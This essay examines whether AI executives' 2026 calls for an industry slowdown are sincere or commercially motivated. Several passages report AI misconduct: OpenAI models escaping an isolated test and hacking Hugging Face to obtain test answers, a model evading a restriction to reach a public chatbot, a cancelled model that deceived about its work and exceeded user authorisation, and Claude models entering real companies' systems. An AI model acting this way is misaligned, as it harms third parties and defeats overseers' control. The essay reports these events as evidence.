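Liability is a weaker reason to worry about the worst disasters, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but its shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion. An executive who cared only about liability would worry about something like Amodei's botnet, which might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but would have little reason to spend more on preventing human extinction, because no one could sue afterwards.

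Sacks also suspects the companies of wanting a government approval process that would override product liability. An executive with that aim would ask for immunity for any company that followed the rules. Amodei's position in November was that a company that followed the rules should still be liable for its own carelessness. This is the opposite of what Sacks expected, although it may partly be a response to his accusation.

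### Selling shares

According to Global Times, Amodei published his September essay the day after Reuters reported that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang told the newspaper that talk of a slowdown suited Anthropic's flotation, because the company could present any weakness in revenue growth as "responsible leadership" on safety.

Growth weakened in the third quarter, but Anthropic blamed its loss that quarter mainly on computing costs and a donation charge, and did not attribute it to caution.

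Anthropic's prospectus did not make slowing down sound attractive to investors either. In the October version, the company disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic listed this delay among the risk factors, then presented it as safety leadership once its shares were trading. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the company also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Investors had good reason to take that warning seriously, because more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

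On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic added a statement that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company judged this by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Investors therefore learned before buying shares that slowing down might cost Anthropic revenue and that its research was speeding up. Zhang's theory would predict a more flattering account of slowing down.

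The law encourages the difference in tone between the prospectus and Amodei's November essay, so an honest company might write both, even though the difference looks suspicious. A company that hides a known risk from investors may have to compensate them later, while its chief executive can use an essay to focus on the benefits of caution.

Tech Trenches also notices that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 always came close to a product launch or a financing event. The three main warnings, on 4 June, 12 September and 30 November, each fell within eleven days of one. How surprising is that? Consider eight events:

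- the funding round announced on 28 May
- the confidential filing for a flotation on 1 June
- press reports about the flotation on 25 August and 11 September
- model launches on 22 September and 9 November
- the public prospectus on 26 October
- the first day of trading on 19 November

About 61% of the days from 28 May to 30 November were within eleven days of at least one of these, so three warnings on random dates would all fall that close about 23% of the time, and more often if the list included other model launches. The pattern is weak evidence that Anthropic chose its dates with business in mind. A sincere executive might also choose a week when people were already paying attention to the company.

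Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its flotation, and they closed at about $97 on the first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The sale was completed on 20 November, and the banks underwriting it also bought all 147 million extra shares available to them (Anthropic, 2026).

Amodei still had a large financial interest in the share price afterwards. Each of the seven co-founders planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A 1% fall in the price would then cost each of them about $180 million. If investors disliked the idea of a slowdown, Amodei's second essay could have cost him a lot of money. The shares rose about 7% that day, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors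 thought of the essay.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. Altman gave safety as the reason in September, but other reasons for waiting had emerged earlier. In June OpenAI said a listing might be some way off because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. Friar told employees in August that it would be public in 2027. She left open an earlier date if business kept improving, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). The concern about valuation that 정 recalls also dates from June. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

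Altman's concern about safety can therefore explain only part of the delay. At most, it ruled out the earlier sale that Friar had left open. The Paypers reports that OpenAI may now list as early as 2027.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful also tells people that it is powerful. The suspicion that such warnings serve as publicity became widespread in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way of saying "most powerful". OpenAI also planned to restrict a cybersecurity product to a small group, so the suspicion applied to it too.

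Amodei acknowledges that a reputation for responsibility is good for business. In his November essay, he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes attract customers too. He considers this useful because other companies then copy the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". His account confirms the commercial benefit that critics point to, but it also explains why a sincere executive would seek publicity.

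The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve both reportedly warned major banks about Mythos, which suggests that the danger was more than a marketing claim. Their warnings are evidence that informed people took the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic had measured it correctly, because both institutions may have relied partly on what the company told them.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Withholding a model is also an unusual way to advertise it, since advertising normally promotes something customers can buy. But Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger was a cover for lacking the computing power to offer the model to everyone. If Anthropic lacked that computing power, it gave up less by withholding the model than Amodei suggests.

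Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test of the advertising theory, because it was the document in which the company most needed to impress investors. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. The length of the risk section is probably due more to lawyers than to marketing. But thezvi found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger quite a lot to look like a normal company, which would be a strange choice if it believed that frightening investors would raise its share price.

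Some people in Silicon Valley and Washington go further and describe the public alarm about AI as a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. Albergotti (2026) rejects that idea in *The real reason not to IPO*. The advertising theory does not depend on coordination, since each company could benefit from sounding alarmed without consulting the others.

### Conflicts with the argument from spending

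Publicity and a successful flotation help AI companies raise money, which they use to build faster. According to the capital-spending argument, however, these companies want to build less. An executive could want new capital now and a slower race later, but a critic who alleges both motives needs to say which one the evidence supports.

| Alleged motive | What the company would want to build | Evidence that would count against it |
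|---|---|---|
| Relief from spending | Less, provided competitors also build less | New long-term contracts for computing power |
| Regulatory capture | As much as before, with fewer competitors | Support for rules that cost the leader most |
| Liability | Safer models, not necessarily fewer | Willingness to remain liable after obeying the rules |
| Flotation | Whatever investors will pay for | Telling investors that caution may reduce revenue |
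| Publicity | More, using the money it raises | Withholding a model that it could have sold |

Critics can easily combine these motives without noticing that they conflict, as the Global Times investigation shows. It lists Anthropic's deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon, as proof that the company is not slowing down. It also reports that Zhang pointed to heavy spending on computing when he said that a slowdown would give Anthropic an excuse for weak growth. Anthropic may have overspent and come to regret it, but it would then probably have stopped signing large contracts. The deals that Global Times cites as evidence of bad faith therefore count against the idea that Anthropic wants relief from spending.

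If new contracts make an explanation more likely, then a failure to sign any must make it less likely, so a critic cannot count both as support for it. Critics have already treated the two companies' opposite decisions about flotation this way. Karpf held Anthropic's decision to go ahead against Amodei, while others treated OpenAI's decision to wait as a sign that Altman was hiding a problem with its valuation. The case against Altman's explanation is stronger, because it also rests on what OpenAI said in June and August.

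## The evidence that executives believe their warnings

### Warnings from before the money

In 2015, before he had an AI company to finance, Altman warned that AI might wipe out humanity. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He thought a program with some other goal might need the resources that people use, and might get rid of people with no more malice than they feel towards the bacteria they wash off their hands. He also wrote that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", because software could improve itself. He and Amodei describe a similar danger in 2026.

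Altman was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. He and his co-founders launched OpenAI that December, and OpenAI has since said that he and Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million for it. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's adjusted operating loss averaged more than $100 million a day. Altman may have had several reasons for writing the post, but data centre costs were not among them.

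Amodei's public record on AI safety goes back to 2016, when he was a researcher at Google. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, he and five co-authors described five practical problems that could lead AI systems to cause accidents. One is "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess might stop looking. Another is the difficulty of supervising work that people cannot check in full. They deliberately left extreme scenarios aside, so the paper shows that Amodei was already working on controlling AI in 2016, but not that he feared extinction at the time.

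The companies' founding aims are weaker evidence, because a noble aim helps with hiring. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. OpenAI's founders said its purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person, benefits everyone. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, started their company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose was the long-term benefit of humanity. But Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that Musk, who drafted much of OpenAI's mission, told Altman in December 2015 that the "whole point" of announcing it was "to attract top talent".

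In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heavy spending had already begun by then, with Microsoft putting billions of dollars into OpenAI, and the statement didn't commit the signatories to any action. Musk had gone further in March, the month he incorporated xAI, by signing an open letter that asked companies to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months.

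### What OpenAI's founders told one another

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned the charitable mission he had funded. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in the spring of 2026 and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case made public many of the founders' emails, which are useful evidence of what they believed because people who invent a danger for the public have less reason to pretend in private.

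On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". Field's list of exhibits also includes Altman's October plan for a Safety Board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November Musk wrote that he would give the project time his other companies needed because, if he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief".

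The founders also discussed whether their plan was dangerous. They had promised to spread AI as widely as possible, and Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared this to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. Someone emailed the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied in January 2016 that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AGI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange shows that the founders took the danger seriously in private, but also that they valued their public commitment to openness partly because it attracted staff.

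In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should put more effort into safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He seems to have both feared AI and known that a reputation for caution was valuable.

Altman had a reason to sound worried in his early emails, which weakens them as evidence. He was asking Musk for tens of millions of dollars, and Musk was already worried about AI. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control the company, Altman's co-founders Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was really trying to achieve, and asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. If people who had worked with him for almost two years could not tell what motivated him, his emails can't settle the question for outsiders.

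Much of the fear in the emails is also about who would control AI. Musk contrasted OpenAI with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Brockman and Sutskever worried that Hassabis could use AGI to become a dictator, and they told Musk that the structure he wanted would let him become one too. Someone who fears a rival's control of AI has a reason to go faster. By December 2016 Musk was complaining that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, because OpenAI lacked urgency.

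The testimony of 2026 is less useful than the emails, since Musk and Altman were both trying to win a case. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told the court he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and that he later acknowledged xAI is a for-profit company. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks" of AI (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*), so nobody closely examined what either man believed about those risks. The emails contain very little evidence of what Amodei or Hassabis thought.

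### The summer of 2026

A critic can accept that Altman feared AI in 2015 and still ask why he spent years building it before supporting a slowdown in 2026. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he told an interviewer in June 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He may have been half joking, but in the same interview he said that if he were president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Altman could evidently combine fear with commercial enthusiasm for a long time, so something else must explain his later support for a slowdown.

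Defenders of the executives point mainly to the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July the company disclosed that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. Its staff had been testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards off. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the test answers. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and shut down the more capable of the models, a research prototype.

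The models were cheating, much like the robot that stops looking for mess. Amodei had described this kind of failure ten years earlier, when it mostly appeared in toy examples, and now it had damaged another company. A sincere person with his history would probably have become more worried.

OpenAI also did not choose when the incident became news. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's announcement was likely to raise questions about its liability. At the end of July, Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. If OpenAI had wanted to use the incident to frighten people into supporting a slowdown, it could have described it in much more detail.

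More incidents came to light just before Amodei's September essay. On 9 September, Anthropic said it had found a fourth case of a Claude model getting into a real company's system during a test. Two days later, according to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026), researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software repository RubyGems in May.

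Financial news came out throughout the same period. In mid-August, for example, OpenAI changed several senior executives ahead of a share sale, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and resignations | Financial news | Calls for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 June | | Anthropic files to sell shares | Anthropic asks for the option to slow down |
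| The following week | | OpenAI announces its own filing | Altman and Pachocki suggest a global body that could help slow AI |
| July | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclose the intrusion | OpenAI forecasts a $278 billion shortfall to 2030 | Employees publish their letter on 28 July |
| Mid-August | Safety staff leave OpenAI | OpenAI changes senior executives | |
| 6 September | | | Pachocki says companies cannot responsibly continue at full speed for much longer |
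| 8–11 September | Coxon's resignation becomes news; more incidents emerge | Reuters reports Anthropic's hope of raising $100 billion | |
| 12 September | | | Amodei says the industry must slow down |

The share filings could explain the calls in June, but the intrusion could not, because it had not happened yet. But the executives became much more insistent between June and September, and Anthropic's accounts don't explain why, since the company had just had a profitable quarter. For Anthropic, then, the timing fits fear better than spending. For OpenAI it fits both, because its agents caused the intrusion and its forecast showed an enormous need for cash.

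A change in public opinion may also have affected the timing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's resignation post with a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to anger about data centres, which a majority of Americans began to oppose in February and March 2026. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post.

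Executives who had been afraid for years might have spoken up in September because people were finally listening. They might also have wanted to influence new laws before politicians wrote them without the companies' help. Neither motive has much to do with the cost of data centres. But Pachocki made his statement before Coxon's post spread, so the reaction to Coxon cannot explain the whole change.

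### What employees said, and what it cost them

The employees' letter of 28 July had 1,134 signatures when it appeared and more than 1,200 a day later. Besides Amodei, the signatories included Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They warned that AI could start to develop faster than people could understand or control it, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wanted the option to pause later, with support from outside the companies.

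Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI risked little by signing, because both companies officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signatories included people who set the pace: "It is their company. They could just stop." The risk of losing ground to competitors partly answers him, but the letter is better evidence of what employees think than of what their leaders would give up.

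On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the discourse of rival laboratories was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta was one of the heaviest spenders on data centres, so if a wish to save money were enough to make an executive call for a slowdown, Zuckerberg should have been among the first to do so. He and the chief scientist faced the same company costs but took different positions, which suggests that belief played a part. Zuckerberg also had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, though, because Meta was still trying to catch up.

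People who resign can give up more than people who sign a letter. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. He gave up all his Anthropic stock shortly before the company went public, though Axios doesn't say what it was worth. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, but he accused that company, too, of gambling with people's lives.

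Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join the evaluators at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the systems they are building. He thinks that even keeping AI progress at its present rate could be a win, and he wants independent assessments of AI companies. METR conducts such assessments, so he has an interest in the demand for them, but that interest is small compared with the value of a job at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. He does not mention giving up any shares.

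David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about a month later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He also helped draft the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. It is unclear from reports of his departure whether he gave up any shares, and he had probably earned many of them by then. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said speaking out was his own decision.

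Robinson's criticism also weakens the case for OpenAI's leaders. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports that he objected to the company's habit of releasing systems, finding out what goes wrong and then improving the safeguards. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. If Robinson is right, its leaders are overconfident, and overconfident people can sincerely call a technology dangerous while acting as though they will manage it themselves.

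People still working at Anthropic supported Coxon. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). That would be a strange way to advertise a company about to sell shares. Benton points out that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost ten years, since before there was money in language models.

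Employees own shares, so a critic may suspect that they too benefit from talk of powerful AI. That suspicion is reasonable about those who stayed, and weakest about Coxon. Large holdings also do not always determine what people do. According to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026), Sutskever had about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares in November 2023. That month he joined other directors in dismissing Altman, which could have destroyed much of the shares' value. But the directors complained publicly about Altman's candour and not about safety, so the dismissal is only indirect evidence of fear.

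Employees can also stay quiet to protect their shares. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep the stock they had earned. The public silence of most people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were unconcerned.

A stronger reply is that employees' sincerity doesn't show that their employer is sincere. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left, and disbanded two other teams with related work in October 2024 and February 2026. The members of these teams were presumably worried about AI, but executives broke up the teams anyway.

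Most of the evidence about the executives themselves is secondhand. The Turkish news site Harici reports Coxon as saying that top executives sound cautious in public but privately express the same fears as their researchers. If so, they have been understating their fear, whereas critics accuse them of exaggerating it. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he did not say which executives he meant.

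### Researchers with no data centres to pay for

Many people who would save no money from a slowdown are also afraid of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher in Montreal and another pioneer of the field, signed both the call for a six-month pause and the statement on extinction.

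Surveys suggest that such worries are common among researchers, though usually milder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. But Grace had found the same median in a smaller survey in 2016, long before companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

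These results show that the fear is reasonable enough for many well-informed people to hold it. They do not show what motivates the executives, because a cynical executive looking for an excuse would naturally choose a danger that respected scientists already believed in.

Surveys of AI researchers make it more plausible that Amodei and Hassabis, who both worked as researchers, believe their warnings. If between a third and a half of researchers think the chance of disaster is at least 10%, it would not be surprising if either man did too, and a critic who says that one of them is pretending needs evidence about him in particular. The surveys are less informative about Altman and Musk, who are not researchers. Researchers can also honestly disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued for years that fears of extinction are misplaced.

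### How a frightened person comes to build AI

The strongest objection to the executives' sincerity is that they have built the technology they fear as fast as they could. In an email of May 2015, Altman gave the reasoning that allowed them to do this. He argued that nobody can stop AI from being developed, so it matters who develops it first, and it should be someone other than Google. The argument also requires believing that one's own group would be more careful, and that it can influence the outcome only if it has the best models. An executive who accepts all of this will raise money, buy computing power and race, and will regard doing so as safety work.

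Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to build it more safely at Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI because he trusted none of these companies. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor. Even if every founder sincerely believes that their own company is the most careful, most of them must be wrong.

Motivated belief is most likely to enter when an executive compares himself with his competitors. Quitting would cost him a fortune, and to justify staying he doesn't need to believe that AI is safe, only that his competitors are worse than he is. Suppose he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if his company leads and 15% if a rival does. If he stays in the race, he has an even chance of leading, but the extra competition adds two percentage points to the risk. Staying then means a risk of 14.5%,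 slightly less than the 15% he expects if he quits, so he stays. But if the true figure for the rival is 13%, staying means a risk of 13.5% and quitting means 13%, so he should quit. The numbers are invented, but they show that a small bias against a competitor can turn a reason to quit into a reason to continue.

Coxon noticed something like this bias. He told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Benton describes the same problem from the employees' side. If they stop, they expect less conscientious people to replace them, but if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm. People who fear AI may still choose to work on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at more than 10%, later left a grant-making organisation to help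 design Claude's character at Anthropic.

A joint slowdown suits executives in this position because none of them has to let someone they distrust take the lead. That makes their call for one easier to believe, but it also means they have asked for the remedy that requires the least sacrifice from them.

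## Whether the companies slowed their own work and spending

On 13 September 2026, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post that Townhall reproduces, he reminded Amodei and Altman that their companies set the pace at the frontier and had claimed their lead was widening. If their unreleased models alarmed them, he wrote, they needed nobody's permission to slow down. Doing so would earn them goodwill, but if they refused, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

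Sacks left the executives no way to prove that they were afraid, because he had already attributed slowing down to good business. His demand is still useful because it draws attention to the training runs, releases and contracts for computing power that the companies control.

### Slowing down alone

In June, Anthropic conceded that one company could pause more easily than several, but argued that this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (quoted in Fortune). OpenAI argued that week that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

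Whether Anthropic's answer is a good one depends on how far ahead the companies are. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of the best Chinese company, and neither slows down. A six-week pause would halve Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. A six-month pause would put it three months behind OpenAI but still three months ahead of the best Chinese company.

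If Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped for six months, on these figures Anthropic would still be three months ahead of China, but OpenAI would be level with it. Google might also overtake them both. It has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, although Alberto thought in September that other companies would struggle to catch up with the two leaders. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Google's claim that the latest model ranks first on an index of coding agents. Raschka's estimate that the best open-weight model is only 93 days behind also makes a six-month pause look more dangerous, although he compared only models that the public can use.

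Sacks advised the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence. Courts might treat such an agreement between competitors as a cartel, but in the same post he told the companies to stop pretending they needed relief from antitrust law.

OpenAI had already paused briefly on its own in August. It released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, and so many people used it that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI plainly kept its place at the frontier after a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic's answer is therefore a poor reason to refuse a lone pause of that length, though it is a good reason to refuse one of half a year.

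### What OpenAI stopped

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

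The intrusion was only one of the triggers. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have "critical" hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never paused development over safety before.

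OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored. Heath (2026) called this a substantial tax, though it did not apply to all of OpenAI's internal inference. Heath also thought that investors would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a listed company.

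Siegler noted in August that cynics had other explanations for the lull in frontier AI development, including runaway spending and a shortage of computing power. A two-week pause does little to cut spending, because OpenAI owes rent on its chips whether or not it trains anything. The shortage is a better explanation, because OpenAI could have used the idle chips to serve paying customers. But the pause covered specific kinds of training that OpenAI judged unsafe, and OpenAI gave priority to safety research when it reopened its systems. It would have had little reason to organise the pause this way if it only wanted to free up chips.

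The next pause began on 20 September, eight days after Altman publicly agreed with Amodei. During training, a research model meant to work offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools.

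During the suspension, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before ending the 11-day pause on 1 October. The pause therefore had a real purpose. OpenAI spent about $580 million on research and development every 11 days in 2025 and is spending more in 2026. The pause wasted only part of that spending, since smaller projects and the staff's other work could continue.

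OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, and confirmed the decision on 28 September. The model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but more deceptive about what it had done, and it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. No outside incident forced the decision. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI later cited the cancellation as an example of pacing and said its new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

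### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic did not announce its biggest changes of the spring at the time. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns. The freeze lasted about a month. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments, some of which rewarded models for cheating. It first described the freeze on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

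That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Even at $1 million a year per engineer, three months of their time would cost less than $40 million. Delaying the features may have cost the company more.

The summer's pauses followed specific incidents. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real companies' systems during tests. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August.

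Anthropic seems to have kept these pauses quiet when publicity would have helped it look careful. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. If it had paused the training mainly to improve its reputation, it would probably have announced the pause before OpenAI announced its own.

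Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, welcomed both companies' pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Amodei's September essay offered only part of this. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that Anthropic committed to only one thing on its own, letting outsiders watch it. Any measure that would slow it down depended on other companies or governments.

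By 30 November Anthropic had gone further. Amodei's second essay listed several steps that it was taking on its own:

- It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted this, Amodei wrote, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.
- It held back the general release of some advanced models until it could detect misuse better. It also delayed the full internal use of one model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.
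- It would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones. Safety research was exempt.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others. They included some senior team leaders.
- It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

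Smaller research projects continued during the delay, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* notes.

### Repairs and costly signals

The companies' pauses after incidents do not necessarily mean that their executives fear AI. An executive who cared only about money would also stop training a model that had just broken into someone else's computers, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. Pauses without an incident are better evidence of fear, provided that the company loses something by pausing.

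| Step | Length | Trigger | Probable cost | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes its training environments, April | About a month | Flawed environments | Staff time | Repair |
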